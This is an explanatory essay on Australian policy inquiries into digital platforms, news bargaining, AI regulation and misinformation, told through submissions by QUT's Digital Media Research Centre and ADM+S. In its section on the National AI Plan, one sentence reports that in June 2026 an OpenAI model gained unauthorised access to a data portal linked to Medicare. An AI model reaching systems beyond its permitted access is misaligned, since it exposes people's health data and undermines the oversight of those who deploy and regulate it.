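# Submissions by QUT's Digital Media Research Centre and ADM+S to Australian inquiries on AI, platforms and misinformation

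## The two research centres and the competition regulator's platform inquiries

The Digital Media Research Centre (DMRC) is a research centre at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. Its staff study how people use social platforms, how news and falsehoods spread on them, and how the companies that own them set the rules. ADM+S, a larger, national centre whose full name is the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, began in 2020 and brings together nine universities, including QUT. It studies technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement, whether by fixed rules or by machine learning. Researchers from the two centres have advised Australian governments on digital platforms since the late 2010s and on artificial intelligence since 2023, largely through submissions, which are written responses to public inquiries or consultations.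 Submissions have no legal force, and the government need not answer them.

Public money supports both centres. QUT runs DMRC, whose researchers also win project grants from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the federal agency that funds university research. The ARC set up ADM+S and funds it directly. ADM+S (2026) describes newer projects that map the uptake of generative AI across Australia, alongside older work on who has internet access.

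The two centres share staff. Daniel Angus, Axel Bruns, Jean Burgess, Timothy Graham and Nicolas Suzor all work at QUT, belong to DMRC and are named on a submission that ADM+S sent to a parliamentary committee on social media in June 2024. A QUT researcher can therefore make a submission to an inquiry under the name of DMRC or ADM+S, or as an individual.

James Meese of RMIT University in Melbourne led the work on that 2024 submission and consolidated contributions from seventeen colleagues at several institutions. Meese, Albarrán-Torres and colleagues (2024) warn on the first page of *ADM+S Submission to The Joint Select Committee on Social Media* against assuming that every contributor, or every member of the centre, "subscribes to every comment or recommendation". Its positions therefore belong to the named authors as a group, and quoting a line on news payments as the considered view of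 Bruns or Suzor, for example, would be a mistake.

### The Digital Platforms Inquiry, 2017–2019

Australia's first large inquiry into platforms came out of a Senate deal on media ownership. In 2017 the Liberal-National government wanted to loosen ownership limits but lacked the votes. Flew and Wilding (2020), in *The turn to regulation in digital communication*, recount how the Nick Xenophon Team, a party with three senators, gave its support in return for a package that included an investigation of the platforms' effect on journalism. In December 2017 the Treasurer, Scott Morrison, assigned the inquiry to the national competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC).

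The ACCC focused on Google, which handled about 95% of online searches in Australia, and Facebook, which took 75% of the time Australians spent on social media. It published an issues paper in February 2018, a preliminary report with 11 recommendations that December, and a final report in July 2019. It called for submissions after the issues paper and again after the preliminary report.

The lists of published submissions on Australian Competition Law's reference page, *Digital Platforms Inquiry*, include none under DMRC's name in either round. ADM+S did not yet exist. Individuals made submissions instead. In 2018 they included David Fagan, an adjunct professor at QUT and former News Corp editorial executive, and Meese, who led the ADM+S document six years later. Meese saw dominant platforms and a drift towards concentration, but thought the market was too underdeveloped for substantive intervention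 on competition. He recommended data-handling reforms. In 2019 Suzor made a submission alone, and Terry Flew of QUT made one with Tim Dwyer of the University of Sydney.

Flew and Dwyer backed tougher rules for platforms. According to QUT's *‘Failure of trust’* (2019), a news item on their submission, they argued that platforms increasingly behave like media companies but escape the regulation that binds broadcasters and newspapers. They wanted one framework for all of them, regardless of how content is delivered, which they said would give firms certainty and the public more confidence in the accuracy of news. As evidence, they cited a series of scandals, including the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook users' data, as well as the role of recommendation systems such as YouTube's "Up Next" in choosing what people see.

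The scandals explain the loss of trust but do less to support the remedy, since a leak of personal data is a privacy failure that media content standards would not have stopped. The platforms also rejected the comparison with media companies. Twitter told the ACCC that its users decide what they see by choosing whom to follow, and Facebook described its core function as connecting friends and family.

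How much did academics count for in all this? Flew, Gillett and colleagues (2021), in *Return of the regulatory state*, sorted the submissions into thirteen categories by type of author and then compared the issues raised with the ACCC's conclusions. A selection of their counts:

| Type of submitter | On the issues paper | On the preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Academics, research centres, think tanks, independent experts | 9 | 14 |
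| Charities, non-profits and advocacy groups | 5 | 19 |
| Media companies | 13 | 13 |
| Digital platforms and their representatives | 7 | 11 |
| All submitters | 68 | 114 |

The category that included academics made up about an eighth of submitters each time. The number of advocacy groups nearly quadrupled, but they joined late. Both academics and advocacy groups wrote mostly about privacy and copyright, which were not at the core of the inquiry. Flew and colleagues conclude that civil society had limited influence and that the ACCC framed its final report mainly around the concerns of media companies, especially News Corp Australia. That conclusion rests on their reading of the documents, because counting submissions cannot establish influence. Not all of them were outsiders, since Flew had made a submission himself and Rosalie Gillett worked at DMRC. Still, their finding is unflattering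 to their own profession, which is some reason to believe it.

The government responded in December 2019 and, by the same authors' count, accepted 19 of the 23 final recommendations.

### Gray's submission of 2021

The ACCC then held a second inquiry, into digital platform services, which ran for five years and produced a series of interim reports. In early 2021 the ACCC was looking at search engines. It proposed choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine instead of leaving them with the one that came with their device.

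The ACCC's website hosts a two-page reply dated 15 April 2021 under the file name "Digital Media Research Centre". Joanne Gray, a lecturer at QUT and chief investigator at the centre, prepared it alone. Gray (2021), in *Submission in response to the digital platforms service inquiry*, supports choice screens but argues that they are far from enough. The big firms have economies of scale and stores of data that keep growing because the firms are already big. Newcomers can't match either advantage, so competition is unlikely to appear by itself, and choice screens don't lower the barriers to entry.

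Gray asked for two structural changes. The first was antitrust action to break up vertically and horizontally integrated firms, with merger rules to stop incumbents from expanding by buying other companies. The second was standards for data portability, so that people can take their data to a rival service, and for interoperability, so that rival services can work together. She also called for public investment in digital infrastructure on the scale of a national broadband or high-speed rail programme.

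Gray cited official reviews in Britain, the European Union, Japan and Brazil, and offered no evidence of her own. She did not say which firms to split, or where. Jurisdiction is the obvious difficulty, because the firms are American and Australia is a small part of their business. Gray partly conceded this. She pointed to a tally of more than 88 platform inquiries and reviews around the world between 2016 and 2020 as a sign of political will without coordination, and urged Australia to lead a joint effort. Facebook also disputed the premise. Meta's *Facebook Australia’s response to the ACCC Digital Platforms Inquiry Issues Paper* described the company's market as "fiercely competitive", which the ACCC's findings on market power contradict.

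Progress since then has been slow. The ACCC recommended new competition and consumer protection measures for platforms in September 2022, and the government supported all of them in principle in December 2023 (ACCC 2024). By August 2024 the work had "largely stalled", according to the think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the ACCC Digital Platforms Services Inquiry* (2024). The ACCC was still calling for new regulation when the inquiry ended in June 2025 (Gosby 2025, *ACCC recommends overhaul of digital platform laws*).

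### From oversight to payments

One product of the first inquiry, the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, quickly became law. It allows a minister to "designate" a platform. A designated platform must negotiate with Australian news businesses over payment, and if the talks fail, the dispute can go to binding arbitration. Meese and colleagues argue that this approach was a mistake and trace it through successive versions of the plan.

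Meese and colleagues start from the ACCC's preliminary report of 2018. News publishers had complained that platforms changed their policies unilaterally, ranked stories by methods outsiders could not inspect, and kept the valuable data about readers. The ACCC treated this as a problem of missing information, and wanted an authority to monitor how platforms rank news and advertising, an idea nicknamed the "algorithmic regulator". On Meese and colleagues' reading, the ACCC did not discuss payments from platforms to publishers. It raised the funding of journalism separately, and asked for views on grants to small and regional publishers, tax offsets, and tax deductions for subscriptions.

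In its 2019 final report, the ACCC dropped the proposed algorithmic regulator, which Google and Facebook had strongly opposed. It also set aside the tax measures as inefficient, with little explanation according to Meese and colleagues, and preferred a bargaining code. Early drafts of the code still combined oversight with payment. For example, they would have required Google and Facebook to give 28 days' notice of algorithm changes that affected news.

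The decisive change was a criterion for designation that legislators added at the last minute. The minister must consider whether a platform has already contributed to journalism through agreements with news businesses. The code's duties bind only designated platforms, so a platform that signed enough private deals could hope to avoid designation and the rules on transparency and on discrimination between publishers. Meese and colleagues call the result "a deregulatory instrument".

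They support this with research on how the deals worked. Agreements covered more than 60% of the news sector, which they count as a partial success. But each platform knew what it was paying every publisher, while editors told interviewers they had no idea what their competitors were getting. Publishers with deals gained an advantage over those without, and only a fraction of the hundreds of regional and rural newspapers had one. When Meta's agreements expired, it chose not to sign new ones, as the code allowed. Designation would probably have led Meta to remove news from Facebook, as it had in Canada, where small publishers suffered most.

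The code was based on the assumption that every big platform needs news, which Meese and colleagues think is false. Google values news more than Meta does. Engagement with news posts on Facebook had been falling since 2022, which fits Meta's statements that it had lost interest in news, though Meese and colleagues don't claim a causal link. Facebook had said much the same in 2018, when it put news at under 5% of what people shared. A low figure suited a company that might have to pay for news, but the later evidence makes it seem more credible.

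The ACCC's chair, Rod Sims, justified payments by citing a "fundamental bargaining power imbalance": publishers depended on Google and Facebook, which could each do without any one publisher. The ACCC also regarded journalism as a public good, which benefits people who never pay for it and which advertising used to fund. If lost revenue is the problem, knowing how an algorithm ranks stories doesn't solve it. Google denied causing publishers' revenue problems and objected to paying for links and extracts. In Mumbrella's *Google Australia boss warns ACCC’s algorithm proposals risk ‘poor outcomes’*, its Australian head, Mel Silva, also warned against scrutiny of its algorithms.

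The ADM+S argument is strongest on the designation criterion, because the wording is in the statute. The claim that payments displaced an original plan needs some qualification. Seven West Media, a broadcaster and publisher, was already complaining in 2018 that platforms profited from content they had neither funded nor bought at a commercial price. The demand for payment was there from the first round, but the ACCC only later became willing to take it up. Nobody knows whether an algorithmic regulator would have helped journalism more, because Australia never tried one.

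Parliament has since closed the loophole that Meta used. On 20 August 2026 it passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a levy of 2.5% on the Australian advertising revenue of large search and social media platforms, whether or not they carry news. Stan (2026) sets out the terms in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. The levy applies above A$250 million in local advertising revenue. A platform can reduce it to zero by striking deals with at least eight news businesses. Deals with large publishers count at 150% of their value and deals with small and medium-sized publishers at 200%, but no single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy.

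A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue would owe a levy of A$25 million. It could offset the full levy with about A$16.7 million in deals with large publishers, or A$12.5 million with smaller ones, so signing deals would cost less than refusing. Critics quoted in AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) still thought the incentive was too weak, because the government had narrowed the revenue that the levy applies to while raising the rate.

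The levy addresses one of Meese and colleagues' objections, since a platform gains nothing by dropping news. The minimum of eight deals and the cap on each should also spread the money more widely. But the reported terms do not require platforms to explain how they rank news, and journalism still depends on the platforms' advertising income. The large publishers have also kept their influence. Days before the vote, the government cut the cap from 25% to 17%, then restored it to 25% after Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). The scheme does not cover AI platforms, although OpenAI was already paying News Corp for content in 2024.

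## The Safe and Responsible AI consultation, from 2023 to the proposed guardrails

In June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, the federal industry department published a discussion paper on whether Australia needed new rules for AI and what they should look like. ADM+S replied on 4 August. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, led the work and consolidated contributions from 27 colleagues, including Burgess, Graham and the legal scholar Henry Fraser from QUT. The department was considering a risk-based approach, in which regulatory duties increase with the assessed risk of a system or its use. In *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) gave the idea qualified support but thought "AI" was the wrong thing to regulate.

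### Robodebt and the trouble with an AI law

Weatherall and colleagues wanted the law to target what people and organisations do and the results, whatever technology they use. A special regime for AI would give firms a reason to avoid systems labelled as AI, or to insist that their own systems aren't AI. Experience with the New South Wales government's AI assurance framework suggested to them that firms would do the latter. An AI law would also miss the harm that simple software can do.

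Their example was Robodebt, an unlawful federal scheme that began in 2015 and demanded repayments from people who had received welfare. It compared annual tax records with fortnightly benefits and often assumed that people had earned their income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, $26,000 in total, and has no job for the other 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and correctly reports that she has no income. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. She therefore appears to have been overpaid, and the system issues a debt. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights she worked, but that doesn't offset the debt because she drew no benefits then.

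The faulty step is a division by 26. No AI is involved, and a law confined to AI would not have touched it.

Robodebt is a strong argument against limiting the law to AI, but it is less useful as a guide to what the law should contain, because the scheme was already unlawful and still ran for years. Its victims lacked a quick way to stop it. Weatherall and colleagues admit in a footnote that ADM+S's preferred category, automated decision-making, also leaves a gap, because a chatbot that produces abusive messages isn't deciding anything about anyone. They also asked the department to define "foundation model", a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many different tasks. They had good reason to ask, although this would be a definition based on technology.

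### Duties to reduce risk, and who rates it

AI can harm many people before any court hears a case, so Weatherall and colleagues wanted developers to look for risks at the design stage and keep monitoring after release. But they argued that a duty to manage risk achieves little unless a firm that neglects it is liable for the harm under an enforceable law. The European Union already had strong data protection law and an established network of product certifiers when it was drafting its AI Act, so Australia could copy the Act's risk management rules and still get much weaker results. One option they raised was to let injured people recover damages when a firm had failed to assess or reduce a risk properly. The law would presume that the failure caused the harm, since an individual would struggle to prove it.

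The department's three risk levels had problems too. Low-risk systems were those whose impacts are minor and "limited, reversible or brief", so it was unclear where a severe but short-lived harm belonged. The government can restart a benefit payment that it wrongly stopped, but by then the recipient may have missed the rent and lost their home. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that Canada's four levels might be a better model.

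The discussion paper seemed to leave each organisation to rate the risk of its own system. The organisation usually knows its system best, but it has an incentive to understate the risk to avoid the heavier duties. The EU's draft instead had legislators list the high-risk uses, but such a list can catch harmless systems. For example, software that assigns exam grades might be dangerous, but not all software that helps to process exam results is.

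As a compromise, Weatherall and colleagues proposed that regulations name certain uses as high-risk by default. An organisation could rebut the default with a written assessment justifying a lower rating, which it would have to keep for any later audit or dispute. The law could also require a named person to endorse the classification, and public agencies might have to publish theirs in a register.

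This sensibly makes the party with the information do the persuading. But a firm can write a self-serving assessment and file it away. Someone has to read these assessments, and the same submission describes Australia's regulators as underfunded and overworked.

Weatherall and colleagues also offered a public-interest balancing test, familiar from freedom of information law, as an alternative to risk assessment, mainly for the public sector. They drew on the American law professor Margot Kaminski, who had argued that risk regulation tends to take a proposed use as given and look for ways to limit the damage, without asking whether the benefits are real. Under the test, an agency would have to list the considerations on each side, such as a privacy risk and a projected improvement in customer service, and record how much weight it gave each. A court or tribunal could later review the record.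 An agency that badly wants a project could still weigh things in its own favour, and listing dollars saved beside a person's distress doesn't make the two comparable. But the test would at least have required someone to write down why the savings from Robodebt justified sending debt notices to people who might owe nothing.

### Enforcement, supply chains and human oversight

Australia has no federal human rights act, and in 2023 only Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory had their own. People with discrimination or privacy complaints under federal law generally had to go to a regulator first. Regulators tend to settle complaints through mediation, which may help the person who complained but sets no precedent and leaves the faulty system running. Harms that are small for each person but spread over thousands can go unaddressed because each complaint looks too minor to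 pursue. AI also makes harm harder to prove, because a model can pass every test and then fail once in a way that the victim cannot reproduce.

Weatherall and colleagues proposed class actions, individual rights to sue, and standing for advocacy groups and competitors, of the kind environmental groups already have under one federal statute. They expected such cases to be rare, because litigation is hard and expensive, but thought the possibility of a suit would change how firms behave.

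Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies build one product. Bello y Villarino and Weatherall (2023), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, give the example of a system that assesses mortgage applicants. One company, probably overseas, develops the foundation model. A second adapts it for the bank, the bank installs it, and an employee at a branch uses it. The employee may be the only one of the four in New South Wales. If the model is biased against some applicants, perhaps only the first company can fix it, but that company has no contract with the applicants and may owe them no duty under negligence law. Weatherall and colleagues thought that Australia's consumer guarantees would probably apply to the seller of the finished application but not to the developer of the foundation model.

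The department had suggested a "human in the loop" as a safeguard for medium- and high-risk systems. Weatherall and colleagues were sceptical, because monitoring gets harder as the automated task gets more complex, and a person is sometimes too slow, for example when a satellite has to avoid debris. A legal duty to involve a human can also backfire. In *Pintarich* (2018), a majority of the Federal Court held that a decision requires a human mental process. The tax office was therefore not bound by what its automated letter had told a taxpayer.

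They read Robodebt the same way. By blaming the lack of a human check, critics let politicians present the affair as a technical mistake. The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 traced it to the government's policy of making recipients disprove their debts so that it could recover money on a large scale. This is persuasive, though a little hard on the critics. An official who asked the woman in the example for her payslips would have cancelled the debt in minutes. The human check would have worked because it put the burden of proof back on the government.

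The risk-based approach is hardest to apply to foundation models, because it depends on foreseeing what a system will do, and even experts had failed to predict some abilities of the largest models. A use that is low-risk today can become high-risk after an upgrade. Nobody in the supply chain sees all the effects, so Weatherall and colleagues called for a mechanism to collect reports of downstream harm and pass them to whoever can act. They also worried that a handful of companies would control access to knowledge, and suggested guaranteed access for Australian researchers. On managing the very largest models, they mostly deferred to a submission by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation that works with ADM+S.

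### Transparency, and what it would have meant in O'Brien

Everyone in the debate favoured transparency, but Weatherall and colleagues complained that each meant something different by it. They broke the term into four questions: for what purpose, for whom, of what, and how? An investigator of a fatal self-driving car crash, for example, needs far more information than the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner. "How" covers whether an organisation publishes information unprompted or only on request, and whether outsiders can study a system without the organisation's help. One way they can do so is through data donation, in which volunteers share what platforms show them.

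It also covers the depth of technical access, which comes at three levels:

| Level | What the outsider gets |
|---|---|
| Descriptive access | Documentation and data logs |
| Query access | The ability to feed in chosen inputs and observe the outputs |
| Debugging access | Everything a developer would have when building or repairing the model |

In *O'Brien*, a 2022 case in a New South Wales tribunal, the applicant had used the state's freedom of information law to ask about an algorithm. Weatherall and colleagues say the algorithm had denied the applicant social housing benefits. The department at first refused the request because a contractor held the information, and trade secrecy was a key reason the request failed.

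Weatherall and colleagues don't apply their scheme to this case, but it is easy to apply. The purpose is to contest a decision, so the applicant and the tribunal need to know which facts about the applicant the system used and how those facts produced the result. Descriptive access would supply the rules and the log of the case, but the contractor may want to protect the written rules. Query access avoids much of that conflict because nobody would have to hand over code. The applicant, or an expert acting for them, could change one input at a time, such as household income, and see when the result changes. With enough queries a competitor could reconstruct a simple formula, so the tribunal might need to limit the number of queries or keep the results confidential. Debugging access would make sense only if the results looked wrong and nobody could explain why, and then only for an independent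 expert under a duty of secrecy.

Weatherall and colleagues propose a general remedy that is easier than any of this. When governments buy these systems, they can make disclosure to regulators, experts or the public a condition of the contract.

### The claim that nobody can detect AI content

Weatherall and colleagues wrongly argue in the submission that universal approximation theorems, a family of results about neural networks, imply that there will never be a generally reliable technical way to tell AI-generated content from human content. They cite a Wikipedia article for this claim.

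Under a standard version of the theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error, some neural network with enough units stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this network or that enough data exists to try. Concluding from it that text will be undetectable requires assuming that developers will build a model whose output matches human writing almost perfectly, which is the point at issue. The theorem applies equally to detectors, which are often neural networks too.

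There are better arguments for the same worry. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on any detector's performance. Let *d* be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is 0 if the two have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. A detector's score, measured as the area under its ROC curve, cannot exceed ½ + *d* − *d*²/2, where ½ is chance and 1 is perfect. At *d* = 0.2 the limit is 0.68. The closer machine text comes to human text, the closer the limit comes to chance. However, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that small differences add up, so a detector with enough text can succeed unless the two distributions are the same.

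In practice, detectors have had mixed results. Dugan and colleagues tested them on more than six million generated texts in the 2024 RAID benchmark, and found that changes to the sampling settings, deliberate disguises and unfamiliar models easily caused errors. That supports a cautious policy, such as never punishing a student on a detector's result alone, but it doesn't show that detection can never be reliable. Watermarks, which a developer adds to the output, don't rely on natural differences between human and AI writing, though Weatherall and colleagues rightly doubted that anyone could impose them on openly available models.

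### From the interim response to the guardrails

The government received more than 500 submissions. *ADM+S acknowledged for contribution to Commonwealth Governments’ discussion paper* (Nickels, 2023) quotes an article in which the industry minister, Ed Husic, said that most technology companies preferred to update existing laws, while consumer and human rights groups wanted explicit AI laws. Husic singled out ADM+S for its list of existing laws that needed work, from copyright and privacy to the rules for doctors, lawyers and financial advisers.

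The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) reports that the response cited the submission and drew on it for a diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's life. The diagram is weak evidence of influence on policy, but the appointments that followed are stronger evidence. The government set up an AI Expert Group to work on rules for high-risk AI, and its members included Weatherall, Suzor and a third ADM+S researcher, Jeannie Paterson.

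In May 2024, Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) repeated much of the earlier argument in *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* and compared two foreign models more closely. Canada's directive on government automated decisions applies whatever the technology, and is simple enough to serve as a blueprint for a first step. But it mainly prescribes procedures and bans few harmful uses outright. The EU's AI Act does ban some uses, and requires operators of high-risk systems to reduce the risks to an acceptable level before putting the systems into use. It is also very complicated and leaves much of the detail to technical standards bodies, which have no obvious authority to decide what risk is acceptable in, say, policing. In its final report in November 2024, the committee recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI.

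By then the government had published its own plan. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) summarises that September 2024 paper, which proposed ten binding duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including testing, transparency, human oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions. The government could add these duties to existing laws, pass framework legislation that adapted those laws, or write an Australian AI Act.

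ADM+S researchers backed the last option. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) called the guardrails incomplete but an important step that the government could take right away. They wanted an Act to set the basic duties and leave the details, including which systems count as high-risk, to binding instruments that ministers could update without a new statute. They also wanted a central AI body to keep the scheme current, and thought stricter rules for the public sector could start immediately. None of the three researchers from the Expert Group signed the submission, which was proper because they had helped develop the proposal.

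This is in tension with the August 2023 position, because an AI Act's scope depends on a definition of AI, and Robodebt would probably have fallen outside that definition. The best defence is the practical one that the guardrails were on offer and would have required organisations to test systems before harm occurred, which most Australian law does not.

### The case against, and the National AI Plan

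The consultation drew more than 300 submissions, and the industry was less hostile than one might expect. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) supported clear, risk-based rules if they stayed flexible enough for firms to innovate and grow.

A more serious challenge came from the Productivity Commission, an independent government body that advises on economic and social policy. It had made a submission to the consultation, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), and went further in an August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. The Commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that badly designed rules could hold this back. It recommended that the government first review existing laws for gaps,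 and turn to AI-specific law only where existing laws could not handle a harm and no technology-neutral rule would do. It also recommended pausing the guardrails until the reviews were complete.

The commission's premise is close to ADM+S's starting point, that law should address conduct without specifying the technology. They differ on timing, because the commission treated the gaps in the law as still to be found, while Weatherall and colleagues had already listed many and had complained in May 2024 that reform of privacy and consumer law was "extremely slow". At that pace, a pause could last a long time. An amended law may also still act only after the damage is done, although a technology-neutral law could require tests in advance.

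The government sided with the commission in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, which dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. Fifteen months earlier, the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) had reported that its consultations showed the current system was "not fit for purpose". Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the plan "a major reversal". The plan allowed for targeted laws and provided A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI systems. The government also scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser noted in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (March 2026).

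Binding rules returned to the agenda after an accident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory safeguards. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The government had set no date for the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

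These duties partly overlap with the guardrails but bind a different group, the frontier companies that develop the most advanced models. In the mortgage example, they might apply to the company that built the foundation model, but not to the bank that uses it to reject applicants. They would not cover a second Robodebt. Protection against that would have to come from a separate framework for automated government decisions, which, as Fraser (2026) reported in July, ministers had only just listed as a priority.

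## The misinformation bills of 2023 and 2024

In August 2023, DMRC sent the federal communications department a submission on a draft law about false content on digital platforms. The law would have given new powers to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which already regulated broadcasting.

The draft originated in the ACCC's first platform inquiry, after which the Liberal-National government asked the platforms for a voluntary code on misinformation. Their industry association, the Digital Industry Group (DIGI), launched one in February 2021. ACMA repeatedly found that the platforms' reports under the code had too little detail to show whether their measures worked. The government promised legislation in March 2022 but lost office two months later, and the new Labor government published the draft in June 2023.

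### What the draft would have let ACMA do

The Department of Infrastructure's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2023 Guidance Note* (2023) describes escalating powers for ACMA. ACMA could at any time make platforms keep records and hand over information about misinformation on their services, what they were doing about it and how well it worked. It could also publish what it learned. If voluntary efforts proved inadequate, ACMA could ask an industry body to write a code and then register it. A registered code would bind every platform in that part of the industry, including those that had never signed the voluntary code. If the industry failed to produce an adequate code, or in urgent and exceptional circumstances, ACMA could write a binding standard itself.

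A company that broke a registered code could have faced a penalty of up to A$2.75 million or 2% of its global turnover, whichever was greater. For breaking a standard, the maximum was A$6.88 million or 5%. A platform with a turnover of A$100 billion would therefore have risked a penalty of up to A$2 billion for breaking a code and A$5 billion for breaking a standard.

The government intended platforms, not ACMA, to decide which individual posts were misinformation. Codes would deal with platforms' systems, such as those for fact-checking, complaints and advertising revenue from false content. The contents of private messages were excluded.

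The Department of Infrastructure's draft *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2023* (2023) defined misinformation as content that contained false, misleading or deceptive information and was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. It listed six kinds of harm: hatred against a group, disruption of public order or society, damage to democratic processes or government institutions, and harm to health, the environment or the economy. The same content was disinformation if the person spreading it intended to deceive someone. Both definitions excluded professional news, material from accredited educational institutions, anything an Australian government had authorised, and entertainment, parody and satire produced in good faith.

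### A wider problem or a narrower bill

Bruns, Matamoros-Fernandez and colleagues supported action against harmful falsehoods in *DMRC Submission in response to the exposure draft of the Communications Legislation*. They made six recommendations, the first two of which were alternatives. They argued that if the government really wanted to combat misinformation, it needed a broader account of its sources. The draft concentrated on malicious users with new tools such as bots and deepfakes. But some of the most harmful Australian cases, they wrote, had involved politicians, celebrities and newspapers, or had exploited distrust caused by governments' failed policies. Some hadn't involved an outright falsehood, as when leading newspapers used arson figures out of context to play down the role of climate change in bushfires.

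If the government only wants platforms to improve their systems and be open about them, it should say so and call the law a "Digital Platforms Transparency and Accountability Bill".

The wider account is plausible but offers little help in drafting a bill, because it points towards stronger communities and more civic participation, which a broadcasting regulator can't order. The evidence is also uneven. Bruns and colleagues list government-authorised pamphlets on the Voice, a proposed Indigenous advisory body to parliament, among the carriers of harmful misinformation. Their source is a February 2023 news report in which a campaigner for the Voice warned that the pamphlets could spread misinformation.

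The new name was the better idea. It would have described ACMA's powers accurately without changing them, and people are likely to ask who decides what is true when a bill is presented as a way to combat misinformation.

### The bushfire, 5G and referendum research

The submission drew on DMRC's own research. During the 2019–20 bushfires, its researchers studied #ArsonEmergency, a Twitter hashtag that blamed the fires on arsonists. They found that a network of activists and fake accounts had made the hashtag trend and attracted mass media attention. According to Bruns and colleagues, the network "managed to mislead the Australian public".

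This kind of evidence can't support that last claim. Patterns in who posts, how often and alongside whom can reveal coordination, and a trending hashtag shows attention, some of it from people who use the hashtag to object. To learn whether the campaign misled the public, researchers would have to ask people what they believed and compare those who had seen the claims with those who hadn't.

Other DMRC research traced the false rumour that linked COVID-19 to 5G mobile networks. According to the submission, the rumour had little impact until celebrities discussed it and journalists reported on the celebrities. This is useful evidence of how the rumour spread, and it supports DMRC's argument that the role of news media should be considered. It is less useful for assessing harm, because many people who read the celebrity coverage may have thought the idea ridiculous, and a few believers are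 enough to set fire to a phone mast. The department's guidance gives vandalism of communications infrastructure as an example of serious harm.

Graham, who signed the submission, has also analysed more than 360,000 posts on X, formerly Twitter, about the Voice referendum of October 2023. Posts can show which claims circulated and which accounts pushed them, but not whether the claims changed anyone's vote. X had about 2.9 million monthly users in Australia, compared with more than 17 million enrolled voters, and people who post about politics are unusual even among X users.

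This matters for the bill because its central test, whether content was likely to contribute to serious harm, was a causal question. Platforms had to consider how far and fast the content could spread and the severity of its effects. DMRC's methods are informative about the spread but not about the severity.

### Should intent matter?

DMRC's third recommendation was to abolish the distinction between misinformation and disinformation and make serious harm the central test. A false claim about vaccines does the same damage whether or not the person posting it believes it. Platforms can't determine motives from a post, and motives change as it spreads. An influence operation may invent a lie that thousands of people then share sincerely. Bruns and colleagues pointed to false claims of ballot tampering around the 2023 New South Wales election, which led to the harassment of poll workers. Some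 who shared the claims may have wanted to undermine the election, while others had misunderstood what they saw. Telling the two groups apart also takes time, which is short in an emergency.

The draft already covered honest error, because misinformation required no intent. It was therefore already open to the free-speech objection that honest error is a normal part of political argument, and that a law which treats a mistaken voter like a saboteur will discourage ordinary people from speaking. Intent affected ACMA's powers only in clause 35, which limited codes and standards on electoral and referendum content to disinformation. If the ballot-tampering posts counted as electoral content, a code could have addressed the saboteur's post but not the mistaken voter's.

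Dropping the distinction everywhere would have removed this protection from the speech that most needs it. DMRC saw the problem and said the government could keep an exception for political speech in clause 35. The objection succeeds unless the government keeps that exception, in which case the recommendation does little more than tidy up the drafting.

DMRC was also less consistent about intent than it seemed. It argued that nobody can establish motives at scale, but it also wanted the law to consider coordinated sharing, which it said researchers use to infer intent. A network's purpose is easier to infer than a single user's, but hundreds of accounts sharing the same accurate material within minutes might be a foreign influence operation or a well-organised union, so a better test is whether the accounts are fake.

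If intent is irrelevant, more depends on the definition of harm, which two other DMRC members, Suzor and Lucinda Nelson, thought was too broad. They wrote a separate submission with Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs the charity Digital Rights Watch. In *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, O'Shea, Suzor and Nelson (2023) warned that a post advertising an unauthorised protest might count as disrupting public order, content that held police accountable for violence might count as harming a government institution, and criticism of fossil fuels might count as harming a sector of the economy.

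The risk was real but smaller than these examples suggest, because they leave out half the test. The content would also have had to be false or misleading, and the harm serious, which the department took to mean severe and wide-reaching. Still, a protest notice can easily contain a wrong detail, and a platform facing a large penalty may not work out how much the error matters.

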